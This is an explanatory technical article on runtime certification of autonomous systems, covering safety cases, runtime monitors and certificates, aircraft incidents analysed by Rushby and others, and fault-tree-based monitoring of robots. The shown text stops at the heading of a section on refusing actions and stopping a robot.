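# Runtime certification of autonomous systems with safety cases and causal models

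## What it means to certify a system while it operates

Certification is a judgement that a system is safe enough to use. For an aircraft or an industrial robot, engineers and an outside authority normally make that judgement before the system enters service, and it stands until the design changes. Runtime certification leaves part of the judgement until the system is operating. Sensors and software keep checking whether the conditions the safety argument depends on still hold, and the system may take certain actions only while those conditions hold. Researchers have developed the idea for aircraft, robots and road vehicles, and more recently for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own.

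### Certification before deployment

John Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) defines certification as a judgement that deploying a particular system in a particular context will not create unacceptable risks. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives a more legal definition, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations. The two definitions are broadly compatible, since the independent body needs grounds for its decision and the engineers have to supply them.

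Unacceptable risk is sometimes defined numerically. For airborne systems, a standard target is a probability of catastrophic failure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, repeats one explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then each of those hundred conditions must occur less than about once in 10⁹ hours if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet. Nobody can test software for that long. Rushby puts the limit of accurate measurement for software-intensive systems at a failure rate of about 10⁻³, so most of the confidence has to come from reasoning about the design and the circumstances in which the system will operate.

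Such reasoning assumes that the system is fixed and that its designers can anticipate those circumstances. Autonomous systems, which decide and act without human supervision, make both assumptions harder to rely on. A neural network that recognises pedestrians learned its behaviour from examples, and engineers often cannot verify it completely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore favours concentrating formal proof on the conditions in which the whole system can operate safely. Circumstances are also hard to anticipate. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes settings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and goals that nobody has fully specified. A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, and an autonomous car has to do the same.

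Configuration also complicates certification, because some systems are configured only at installation and others reconfigure themselves while running. Even a system that looks unchanged may differ from the one engineers tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists changes that can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure, including a recalibrated sensor, a firmware update and a different payload. Standards gave engineers little help with such changes as of 2020, when Fisher and colleagues reviewed them and found that most contained little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty.

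Some questions, such as whether the radar is clean or the road is wet, stay open until the system runs. A designer can only assume the answers, but sensors can check them during operation. Checking at runtime may also be easier. Rushby points out that a designer must anticipate every future state of the system, while a runtime check need consider only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only a short way ahead.

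### The safety case and its diagram

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. "Assurance case" is the wider term for the same form of argument applied to any critical property, such as security. Safety cases began in Britain after inquiries into petrochemical disasters. They set out their reasoning so that others can examine it. Older, standards-based certification prescribes the evidence, such as a particular kind of test coverage for aircraft software, and leaves the reasoning mostly implicit.

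A safety case has four main parts. A claim is a statement that the case has to establish. Evidence consists of the results of tests, analyses and reviews. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not prove.

Engineers often draw this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, publishes the rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that leads from a goal to its sub-goals. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption. Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach context and assumptions. The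 rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

For example, a small robot might carry parcels along pavements and sometimes have to cross a street. The top rectangle of its diagram might read "The robot is acceptably safe when crossing streets on its route". The strategy below it is to argue over every way a crossing could end in harm, and one sub-goal is "The robot enters the road only if it can reach the far kerb before any vehicle arrives". A circle under that sub-goal might cite speed tests, and an oval beside it might state the assumption that vehicles on these streets keep to 50 km/h. A reviewer can then dispute that specific assumption. The diagram makes the argument easier to challenge, but SCSC states explicitly that it does not make the argument true.

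GSN also uses a hollow diamond under a goal to show that the author has deliberately left it undeveloped. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They tag claims whose evidence can only be gathered during operation and link them to monitors. If a monitor detects a violation, the claim is marked as reopened. Their software so far covers only the design-time stage, so the reopening is specified but not yet implemented.

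### A delivery robot at the kerb

This example uses invented numbers to show how a deferred claim becomes a decision. The robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs 7 seconds to clear a street 6 metres wide, counting its own length. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. Here, the hazard is the robot being in a traffic lane with an approaching vehicle close to it. Whether harm follows depends on the vehicle's brakes and the driver's attention.

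The designers also state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the robot to operate safely: streets up to 6 metres wide, a speed limit of 50 km/h, daylight, and no snow. "Residential streets" would be too vague. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise argues that labels like "indoor operation" leave out the variables that change the risk.

A monitor is a component that observes a running system or its surroundings and reports whether a stated property holds. The robot may cross only if three monitors report yes:

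- The radar detects no moving vehicle within 140 metres.
- The radar has passed a self-test within the last second.
- The motors and battery can sustain 1 metre per second as far as the opposite kerb.

These reports are runtime evidence, meaning observations made during operation on which a claim in the safety case depends. A vehicle at 50 km/h takes about 10 seconds to cover 140 metres, and the robot needs 7 to cross. If all three reports are yes, the software can conclude, under the assumption about speed, that the sub-goal holds for this crossing, and it permits the robot to go. If any report is no, the software refuses, and a careful designer would also treat a late or missing report as a no. After a refusal, the robot switches to its fallback, the simpler or more cautious behaviour that replaces the refused action. In this case, it waits on the pavement.

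Now suppose a car is approaching at 80 km/h, just beyond the 140-metre mark. All three monitors correctly report yes. The car arrives after 6.3 seconds with the robot still in the road. Although nothing malfunctioned, the speed assumption was false and no monitor checked it. The engineers could fit a longer-range radar that also measures speed, but the argument would still rely on another unchecked assumption, perhaps that no car pulls out of a driveway. Adding monitors reduces the number of unchecked assumptions but probably never eliminates them all.

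### What a runtime certificate contains

A runtime certificate is a time-limited conclusion, computed during operation, that stated safety claims hold under the conditions currently observed. In the robot, it could be a short record in memory with five parts, rather than a document.

| Part | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot can reach the far kerb before any vehicle arrives |
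| Conditions | Three monitors report yes; vehicles keep to 50 km/h (an assumption, with no monitor) |
| Period of validity | Departure within 2 seconds of the radar reading |
| Action covered | One crossing, at this spot, at 1 metre per second |
| Fallback | On the pavement, wait; in the road, make for the nearer kerb |

The 2 seconds come from the arithmetic above, where the robot has about 3 seconds to spare and the designers keep one in reserve. While the robot waits at the kerb, the software has to compute a new certificate each time before the current one expires. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives a timing rule for this. Let L be the longest time that a new certificate takes to compute and Δt the interval between checks. If the computation begins while more than L + Δt of validity remains, then more than Δt is still left when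 the new certificate arrives. Once a check finds Δt or less remaining, the fallback takes over. With L at 0.4 seconds and Δt at 0.1, the robot would have to start renewing with more than 0.5 seconds of validity left. The proof assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, which a physical robot can only approximate. It also doesn't establish that the fallback is compatible with the states in which it may take over, so engineers have to check this beforehand.

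That last obligation is harder than it looks because stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* stresses that a sudden stop can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load. If the delivery robot stops halfway across the road, it creates the hazard that the certificate exists to prevent, which is why the table lists two fallbacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also warns that one sensing or timing failure can invalidate both the permission and the fallback. For example, a faulty radar might first let the robot into the road and then leave it unable to judge which way to retreat.

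Permission can also be partial. The robotics survey distinguishes four decisions: allow, restrict, deny and escalate. A robot with a weak battery might be allowed to cross only narrow streets, and one whose radar may be faulty might call a remote operator. Checking should also continue after the robot sets off, because the conditions that justified the crossing can fail partway through. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) reviews methods for authorising a machine's action before the machine commits to it, and likewise includes a test of whether the action stays safe throughout.

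### Regulators' certificates and logs

A regulator's certificate, by contrast, usually covers a product or a type of vehicle and has legal force. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles by type. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment. In session minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

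The delivery robot's on-board software computes its certificate for a single crossing, and the certificate's worth depends on a safety case that people reviewed beforehand. The certificate has no legal force, and no independent body issues it. But a regulator who accepts the safety case has in effect accepted the rule the software uses to permit the crossing.

Monitoring that only logs also falls short of runtime certification because it cannot stop an unsafe action. The UN rules, for example, require vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight, which helps investigators after a crash but does not prevent it. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, distinguish runtime verification, which observes the system and detects violations, from runtime enforcement, which changes what the system does. In their worked example, a car follows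 another travelling at 50 km/h, and a faulty controller would let the gap shrink below the required 10 metres. The enforcer suppresses an acceleration command when the gap is 79 metres and shortly afterwards inserts a deceleration command that the controller never issued.

Not every alarm should trigger an intervention, because an assumption can fail without affecting the manoeuvre in progress. Rushby therefore allows responses that range from a log entry to active recovery. If a robot's motors weaken while it is parked outside a customer's door, for example, a log entry is enough. Designers must choose the response in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what they should specify for each monitored condition: the signal, its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

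### Logical, probabilistic and causal checks

There are three kinds of runtime check, and each leads to a different kind of conclusion from the same monitor reports. The robot's three-yes rule is a logical check, which gives permission if all the conditions hold and refuses it otherwise. Engineers often find the conditions for such a rule with a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of events can cause a hazard. For the robot, an AND gate joins "a vehicle is approaching" to "the robot is still in the lane when it arrives". Under the second event, an OR gate joins the possible causes: the radar missed the vehicle, the vehicle was speeding, or the motors lost power halfway.

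*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well machine-learning components perform in changing situations, criticises runtime monitoring because it typically reports only whether a constraint is violated, without quantified confidence in the probability of failure. A probabilistic check supplies a number, often from a Bayesian network, which is a directed graph of variables with conditional probabilities. Observing some of the variables updates the probabilities of the others. In the robot's network, arrows run from "vehicle present" and "heavy rain" to "radar report".

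Suppose a vehicle is within range a fifth of the time, and the radar has no false alarms but misses 1 vehicle in 1,000 on a dry day and 1 in 50 in heavy rain. If the radar reports nothing on a dry day, the probability that a vehicle is there is 0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8), or about 1 in 4,000. In heavy rain, the probability is about 1 in 200. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the robot crosses on the dry day but waits in heavy rain, whereas the three-yes rule would have let it cross in both conditions.

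A causal check predicts what the action itself would cause. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with functions that determine each one from its causes. In the robot's model, speed might depend on motor power and load, crossing time on speed, and a driver's braking on whether the robot is in the road. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the value x, and the model then recomputes every variable that depends on X. Seeing the robot wait at the kerb is evidence of traffic, because traffic is usually why it waits, but making it wait with do(wait = yes) doesn't change the traffic and gives no evidence about it.

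The difference affects safety because the robot's own records are biased. The robot crossed when the street was quiet, which is part of the reason its past crossings look safe. To predict what would happen under do(cross = yes) when a car is approaching, someone has to specify how drivers react to a robot in the road. Records from quiet streets contain little information about that.

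## Aircraft software: taking the monitored properties from the safety case

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, worked out much of the logic of runtime certification in two papers on aircraft software. In 2007 he proposed "just-in-time" certification, in which software performs some certification checks when the system loads or runs. *Runtime Certification* (2008) added that engineers should take the properties they monitor from the claims and assumptions of the safety case.

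### Moving a check to load time

The 2007 argument begins with the configuration data for an airliner's shared computers, which could run to 50,000 lines. These data determine basics such as how much memory each program gets and which programs can exchange messages, so one error can disable many functions at once. Testing is difficult because there are many possible configurations, and a system may configure itself only once. If there were a single configuration, engineers would check it directly against the requirements. Rushby proposed automating that check and running it at load time, when it only has to cover the configuration about to be installed.

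Only automated calculations can move in this way, not human judgements. Suppose a maintenance program with no safety role shares a critical data store with other software, and must follow a fixed order of steps to keep the store consistent. Conventional certification would prove beforehand that the program always follows the order. In just-in-time certification, a tool uses the same description of the steps to generate a monitor that blocks any step that breaks the order.

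Rushby also wanted components to publish models of their own current behaviour, so that other components could check them. A sensor, for example, could publish an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true value unless the sensor is faulty. Suppose three airspeed sensors publish 268–272, 269–275 and 150–160 knots. If at most one is faulty, the true speed lies in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 269 and 272 knots. In general, 2f + 1 sensors can tolerate f faulty ones. The guarantee no longer holds if more than f fail, so somebody has to decide beforehand that this is unlikely enough.

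Software that assembles or adapts a system from such models might also produce a certificate, much as some theorem provers output a proof that a separate program can check. The certificate would be only as good as the models, which Rushby left to be analyzed at design time.

### Assumptions as premises

Safety cases contain doubts, and a monitor needs something definite to check. Many advocates of safety cases followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument expresses doubt with an adverb: the claim "presumably" or "probably" holds. Automated tools can do little with "presumably". Rushby preferred to keep the logic strict and move the doubt into the premises:

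A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system or design S satisfies the requirement R. For the delivery robot at the kerb, A₁ might be "vehicles keep to 50 km/h", A₂ "the radar detects every moving vehicle within 140 metres" and A₃ "the motors can sustain 1 metre per second". S is the crossing rule, and R is "the robot reaches the far kerb before any vehicle arrives".

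Each assumption is now a separate claim, so engineers can ask what would make it false and what would follow if it were. In the slides for a 2008 talk, Rushby listed four possible grounds for accepting an assumption: a supporting argument, a full set of successful system tests, the absence of any failed test that implicated it, and a check at runtime. If the assumption is stated formally and sensors can observe what it mentions, existing tools can generate the monitor automatically.

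When A₁ fails, the proof no longer supports R, but R may still be true, so logging the failure is sometimes enough. More seriously, if nobody wrote an assumption down, it does not appear on the left of the formula and no monitor will check it. S and R need scrutiny too, because a proof can be valid even when R is the wrong requirement.

### What to monitor besides assumptions

Rushby suggested anomaly monitoring for the assumptions that engineers have missed or cannot check directly. It looks for departures from the software's usual behaviour. The technique comes from computer security, where it is used to detect viruses by the changes they cause in what a program does. A tool first builds a model of normal behaviour, which might consist of relationships between variables that always hold, or of all the pairs of checkpoints that the program passes one after the other. The monitor raises an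 alarm when the running program departs from the model.

Security tools often derive the model from the program's code. That works when a virus has altered a good program, but here the mistake may have been in the program from the start, and a model derived from the code would include it as normal behaviour. Rushby therefore recommended building the model from behaviour recorded during testing. Critical aircraft software is tested very thoroughly, and engineers fix the faults they find, so the recorded behaviour should be mostly correct. An unfamiliar path may still be harmless and merely untested. If that is more likely than a fault, Rushby would log the anomaly without intervening.

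Safety monitoring checks directly whether the system is doing something dangerous. Rushby expected little benefit from taking the monitored properties from the software's low-level requirements, although requirements are an obvious source. DO-178B, the guidelines then in use for airborne software, already called for rigorous testing of the most critical code against these low-level requirements, and the resulting software seemed to meet them very reliably. Larger problems tend to arise in the interactions between units that each work as specified, so monitors on every unit could all find no violation while the aircraft is in danger.

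DO-178B also concerns correctness, meaning agreement with the requirements, and provides little help in deciding whether those requirements are safe. The hazard analysis for the whole aircraft is a better source of properties to monitor, and it already covers the top-level software requirements. Rushby thought that modest changes to existing practice would turn this analysis into explicit safety claims that a monitor could check.

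### Why a deadline matters

In this theory, "safety property" is a technical term for a statement that something bad never happens, while a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A safety property is violated at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect the violation and can sometimes block the step that would cause it. A monitor can never report a violation of a liveness property, because no finite record can refute one. For example, however long the pumps have gone without transferring fuel, the statement "the pumps eventually transfer fuel" may still come true.

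Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline. "The fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" is a safety property, because an hour without activity violates it. Most critical systems control something in real time, so engineers can usually find a suitable deadline. The deadline has to expire early enough for the crew or a backup system to take other action, because detecting the violation doesn't repair the pump.

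### The Boeing 777 near Perth

On 1 August 2005, the pilots of a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur received simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and too slowly. Its nose pitched up, it climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned safely to Perth. The false data came from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and six gyroscopes.

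In Rushby's account, the unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart procedure assumed at most one. He concluded that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because detecting a faulty component is not always feasible. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives a different sequence. Accelerometer 5 failed in June 2001 and began producing high false readings. The unit detected the failure, excluded the sensor and stored a fault record, but after a later power cycle the software did not check that record. When accelerometer 6 failed in 2005, about a second before the upset, the software excluded it and began using accelerometer 5 again.

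So the aircraft already had the information that Rushby thought was unavailable. If someone had written down the rule "no sensor with a recorded failure supplies the flight controls", a monitor for it could have caught the error. Rushby is still right in general, because a sensor may fail without leaving a record.

Anomaly monitoring might also have helped, because none of the certification tests reproduced the full sequence of a high-reading failure, a power cycle and a second large failure. But the software had a legitimate function for readmitting sensors after temporary faults, so a monitor that tracked only the software's path through the code might have detected nothing unusual. The acceleration values were a better signal. The primary flight computer compared them with values from a separate backup unit and limited the extremes, which reduced the severity of the first pitching motion.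 Engineers had decided during development that this comparison was no longer necessary, but the manufacturer kept it.

With about a second's warning, a log entry or a message to the pilots would have come too late. Rushby suggested switching the autopilot to a different source of air data. There had been far more time to respond before the flight. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, trace the incident partly to redundancy that hid the first failure so well that nobody had to act on it. The maintenance computer had a message about the internal fault, but the rules did not require the airline to replace the unit.

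### Fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine over the Netherlands, and a few minutes later another began to fail. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks feeding those engines. According to the UK investigation, AAIB's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), the second engine recovered when the pilots opened the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies, although Rushby writes that both engines flamed out. The aircraft landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

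Two computers controlled the transfers, and the one that rated its own health higher acted as master. At 19:34, about eight hours before the engine lost power, the master's outputs failed, so it could no longer operate the valves or send warnings. It remained master, probably because the other computer rated its own health lower. The investigators could not find out why the outputs had failed, and both computers later passed their bench tests.

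Rushby argued that monitoring the computers' low-level requirements would not have exposed the problem, because those requirements were faulty. He seems right about the rule for choosing the master computer. But the AAIB also found errors in the software of an internal checking processor, which should have shut the master down when a low-fuel warning failed to appear. Ordinary software mistakes therefore played a larger part than Rushby's account suggests.

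Rushby's hourly pump rule would have raised an alarm at around 20:34, almost seven hours before the engine lost power. It would probably also raise false alarms on healthy flights. Once the centre tank is empty, an outboard engine's inner tank normally drains to 4,000 kg before fuel moves forward from the tail, and on this flight it took nearly six hours to fall from 17,200 kg to that level. A better rule would require a transfer to start within a few minutes if the inner tank holds less than 17,200 kg and the centre tank still has fuel.

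The aircraft already had a warning for almost exactly this condition, and it should have appeared at 19:41. Others should have followed, including a low-fuel warning at 02:58, half an hour before the engine lost power. The master was probably still generating these warnings, but it could only send them through its outputs, which had failed. A separate device measured the fuel level independently and should have triggered a backup warning between 704 and 840 kg, which would have left more than 20 minutes at the engine's rate of consumption. The warning computer was programmed to ignore that signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one still appeared to be working.

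In this case, engineers had chosen suitable properties to monitor, but the weakness was in how the alarms reached the crew. The AAIB recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* lists a further recommendation that American rules require low-fuel warnings independent of the fuel control and quantity systems. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Alwyn Goodloe of NASA raises the same concern more generally, arguing that whatever disables a system should not also disable its monitor, and describes running monitors in separate partitions of a computer to isolate them.

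Alarms were also so frequent that crews took them less seriously. Crews on this type of aircraft could expect a fault message from a fuel computer on about half of their flights, and they routinely reset the computer. The pilots of this flight had tried a reset after take-off and were not especially worried when it did not work.

### The displays on Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was approaching Miami when it slowed too much near West Palm Beach. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously hurt. During the upset, the pilots' main displays went blank for two or three seconds, by the captain's estimate. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

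A monitor in the display computers caused the blank screens. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the US accident investigators' letter to the aviation regulator, the computers checked how fast measurements such as the roll angle changed. They treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data, which triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Rushby describes the result as the loss of all instruments, though the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude still worked.

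The monitor measured the roll rate correctly, and a more accurate monitor would have triggered the same reset. A single threshold could not distinguish a failed sensor from an aircraft that was out of control. Other evidence, such as the active stall warning or agreement between independent sensors, could have helped to tell them apart. The NTSB asked for software that would not reset the displays during an upset, and for a notice to pilots that the displays might disappear.

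### Finding the fault and the response together

Rushby concluded from Flight 903 that a reset may be sensible for a display computer considered alone but dangerous for the aircraft. He proposed searching for the diagnosis and the response together, using a model of the whole system that includes its safety properties.

Rushby thought that much of the effort usually spent on identifying a fault before responding to it was unnecessary. A jet engine can go wrong in many ways, but NASA's Faultfinder, an early diagnostic program, had only four responses to choose from: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge the fire extinguisher. Once every remaining diagnosis calls for the same response, there is no need to narrow them down further. The principle is to test each response against every explanation that still fits the evidence. The next section, on robot systems, covers the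 algorithms for finding diagnoses.

The roll-rate alarm on Flight 903 could have come from false data or a real roll. A reset might restore good displays if the data were false, but it would remove the displays when the pilots most needed them if the roll was real. Keeping the displays on and marking the data as doubtful looks acceptable in both cases, since the pilots could compare the data with the standby instruments. A search over the whole aircraft could reject the reset without determining which explanation was true.

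The method works only if its model contains the right possibilities. If the model's designers treat a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible, the search will recommend the same reset. Rushby acknowledged that any guarantee holds only relative to the model, but considered this an advantage because certifiers could focus on the model. With improvised recovery methods, by contrast, engineers have to discover the behaviour by experiment. Rushby offered no implementation and wrote only that he "suspected" system-level diagnosis and response would work best.

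The model should also represent what the operators can see. On the A340, the pilots started moving fuel by hand, but the display did not show the arrows that normally indicate a transfer. They took about six minutes to realise that the transfer was working, and considered other procedures in the meantime. Goodloe adds that several monitors may raise alarms together, each with its own recovery procedure. Engineers would have to verify that the procedures do not interfere with one another, and Goodloe's group had not yet developed a general theory for doing so.

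### Monitors derived from hazard analysis

Rushby said where the monitored properties should come from but gave no procedure for deriving them. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) gives one for a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. It uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. One line of the analysis runs as follows.

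| Step | Emergency-braking example |
|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury in a collision |
| Hazard | Too little distance to the object ahead |
| Unsafe control action | The braking controller brakes without updating its status signal |
| Loss scenario | The speed controller, unaware of the braking, keeps the throttle open |
| Component constraint | The status signal must change when braking begins |
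| Monitored property | If deceleration exceeds a set value, the status signal is not zero |

Detecting different causes of the same hazard requires monitors in different places. Data monitors check what sensors and other controllers supply, network monitors check messages and their timing, and functional monitors check whether a controller's outputs fit its inputs. For example, a functional monitor on the speed controller should report when that controller ignores a correct status signal, while a network monitor should report when the signal arrives late.

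The researchers then injected faults into the simulation. In one run they corrupted the status signal, so that the car braked and accelerated at the same time. Its distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres after 4 seconds, below the required 2.4. The functional monitor on the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The monitors on the network and the speed controller reported nothing, because the network and the controller were working normally with the wrong signal. In another run, a simulated attacker injected sporadic messages into the network, which delayed the sensor data. The network monitor detected this first, and a functional monitor on the braking controller detected the effects later.

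Only a local monitor caught the corrupted signal, but this is consistent with Rushby's low expectations of monitoring individual units. The monitor's property came from a hazard to the whole car, and it concerned a signal between two controllers, which Rushby had also considered worth monitoring. The evidence is thin, though. Gautham and colleagues injected faults that their own analysis had already identified, so the runs cannot show how many hazards the analysis missed. They also tested detection but not recovery, and gave no rate of false alarms.

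Even a careful derivation can produce a property that is precise but wrong. Goodloe gives the example "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path", which a monitor can check but may not be what the safety expert meant. Goodloe's group started instead from a rule that specialists had already validated by simulation and mathematical proof. The rule determines whether a planned manoeuvre will keep two aircraft apart, typically by at least 5 nautical miles. The monitor still needs the other aircraft's position and velocity, which it receives by radio, and the group had not finished formalising its assumptions about how reliable those broadcasts are. Goodloe reports that missing data of this kind often delays monitoring projects and sometimes stops them.

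### What stays before deployment

Rushby saw an opportunity for runtime methods in conditions that designers had not anticipated. He did not propose that they replace certification before deployment, which he thought had become good enough that accidents seldom happened under anticipated conditions. After major structural damage, for instance, adaptive software may try to keep an aircraft under control in ways that nobody could test in advance. A monitor can then check that the software's actions do not violate an essential safety property.

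Using monitors to catch failures in certified software was more controversial, because such software is not supposed to fail. Rushby defended it by citing the incidents above, and he expected most future failures to come from violated assumptions. Some would be oversights, and others would arise when the environment changed but the software did not. The monitor becomes part of the safety case, and engineers have to justify its alarms and the responses to them before the aircraft flies.

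## Robots: from observed events to a decision to continue or stop

Rushby proposed using a model of the whole system to choose a response, but did not build such a model. Robotics researchers have since developed several parts of this approach, mostly using plain logic, in which an event either has happened or has not, and a safety conclusion either follows from the events or does not.

### Comparing abilities with certified limits

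*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes an architecture in which a robot checks whether it is still within the limits of its original certification. The paper calls this self-certification, although the robot does not issue itself a new certificate. A decision-making program, the agent, consults several models. The self model describes the robot's components, their expected behaviour and present condition. The safety model describes the certified boundaries, which engineers extract from the assumptions and mitigations in the safety case. A task model covers the goals and schedule.

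For example, the self model might specify that a sensor sends 20 readings per second. If the rate falls to 10, the agent can treat the sensor as faulty and switch to another, change the mission or notify the operator. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to catch, because the agent can detect the fault only if the self model also describes plausible readings.

The main example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its flight status to its operator at least once per second. That requirement belongs to the model of how the aircraft interacts with people, and the safety monitor checks it. The self model contains a definition of a working antenna:

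working ⇔ (send AND receive)

Suppose the health sensors report a damaged antenna, so "working" is false. Fisher and colleagues infer that the aircraft cannot send, and the monitor reports a violation. But the formula implies only that the aircraft cannot send, cannot receive, or can do neither, so the agent has to find out which. If only receiving has failed, the aircraft can still meet the requirement and continue, as long as no other requirement depends on incoming commands. If sending has failed, the agent looks in the self model for another way to communicate and reconfigures the software to use it. If there is none, the aircraft may have to make an emergency landing.

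Fisher and colleagues proposed this architecture without testing it. They expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents and software cannot easily extract properties from them.

### A fault tree with observable events

A fault tree is easier to convert because it already has a logical structure. The delivery robot's tree is small enough to work by hand. With V for an approaching vehicle, R for a radar miss, S for speeding and M for a loss of motor power, the hazard H is:

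H = V AND (R OR S OR M)

An unobserved event leaves H unknown only when the observed events don't already determine it. Suppose the radar detects a vehicle and the motor controller reports a loss of power. M makes the OR gate true, and together with V it makes the AND gate true, so H is true whatever the vehicle's speed. If the motors are working instead, R and M are false, but S is unknown because this robot cannot measure speed, so the OR gate and H are also unknown. If no vehicle is approaching, V is false, so H is false regardless of the other events.

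Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, generate monitors from attack-fault trees, which are fault trees that also include an attacker's actions. Their extension, the RVAFT, assigns an observable event to every node except the root. Developers draw the tree early in the project. Once a version of the system runs, they prune the branches they don't need to watch and use logs or their own knowledge to choose an event for each remaining node. They then extract one property to monitor from each path through the tree. Software generates the monitor from these properties automatically, but the earlier steps are manual.

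The translation covers four types of gate. An OR gate needs any one of its events, an AND gate needs all of them in any order, and a sequential AND gate needs all of them in a set order. A voting gate needs a minimum number of them, such as two out of three.

### The rover and the radiation reading

Cardoso and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-wheeled rover inspecting a nuclear facility. If the radiation reading reaches 250 units, an arbitrary threshold, the rover should stop work and go to the entrance for decontamination. The root of the tree is "Rover damaged by radiation". Four branches remain after pruning. Two describe a fault, in which the rover stays in the area for 10 seconds or more, and two describe an attack, in which someone alters the destination on its way to the path planner. In each pair, one branch covers a rover travelling to an inspection point and the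 other covers a rover already there.

One recorded run passes through a fault branch as follows.

| Time (s) | Observed event | Condition met in the tree | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | Command to move to point 0 | Rover is moving to an inspection point | Unknown |
| 15.6 | Command to inspect point 0 | Inspection has begun | Unknown |
| 16.1 | Radiation reading of 257 | Reading is at least 250 | Unknown |
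| 30.241 | Command to move to point 1 | Destination is not the entrance, and 14.141 seconds have passed | Fault |

In a second run, the last command came at 17.493 seconds, only 1.393 seconds after the reading, and the monitor reported no fault. The monitors gave the expected verdicts on all eight published traces, one bad and one good for each branch. These traces are examples of detection, but they are too few to show how often the monitors would miss a fault.

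The choice of events also matters more than the results show. The leaf "Rover does not leave the area in under 10 seconds" depends on the time of the next move command, not on the rover's movement. If the control program crashes and sends no command, the verdict stays unknown while the rover remains in the radiation. If the command arrives promptly but the motors have failed, the monitor reports no fault. A timer that starts with the reading and stops when the rover's measured position is outside the area would catch both failures.

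The second run also broke the mission rule, which required the rover to go to the entrance. The rover left quickly but went to point 1. The tree counts a wrong destination only if the rover also leaves late or someone has altered the goal, so the run passed as good.

Cardoso and colleagues measured almost no overhead from the monitors, and it stayed nearly constant as they added inspection points. That is plausible because the monitors only observed messages, without delaying or blocking them. The researchers left recovery for later work.

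### Refusing an action and stopping the robot

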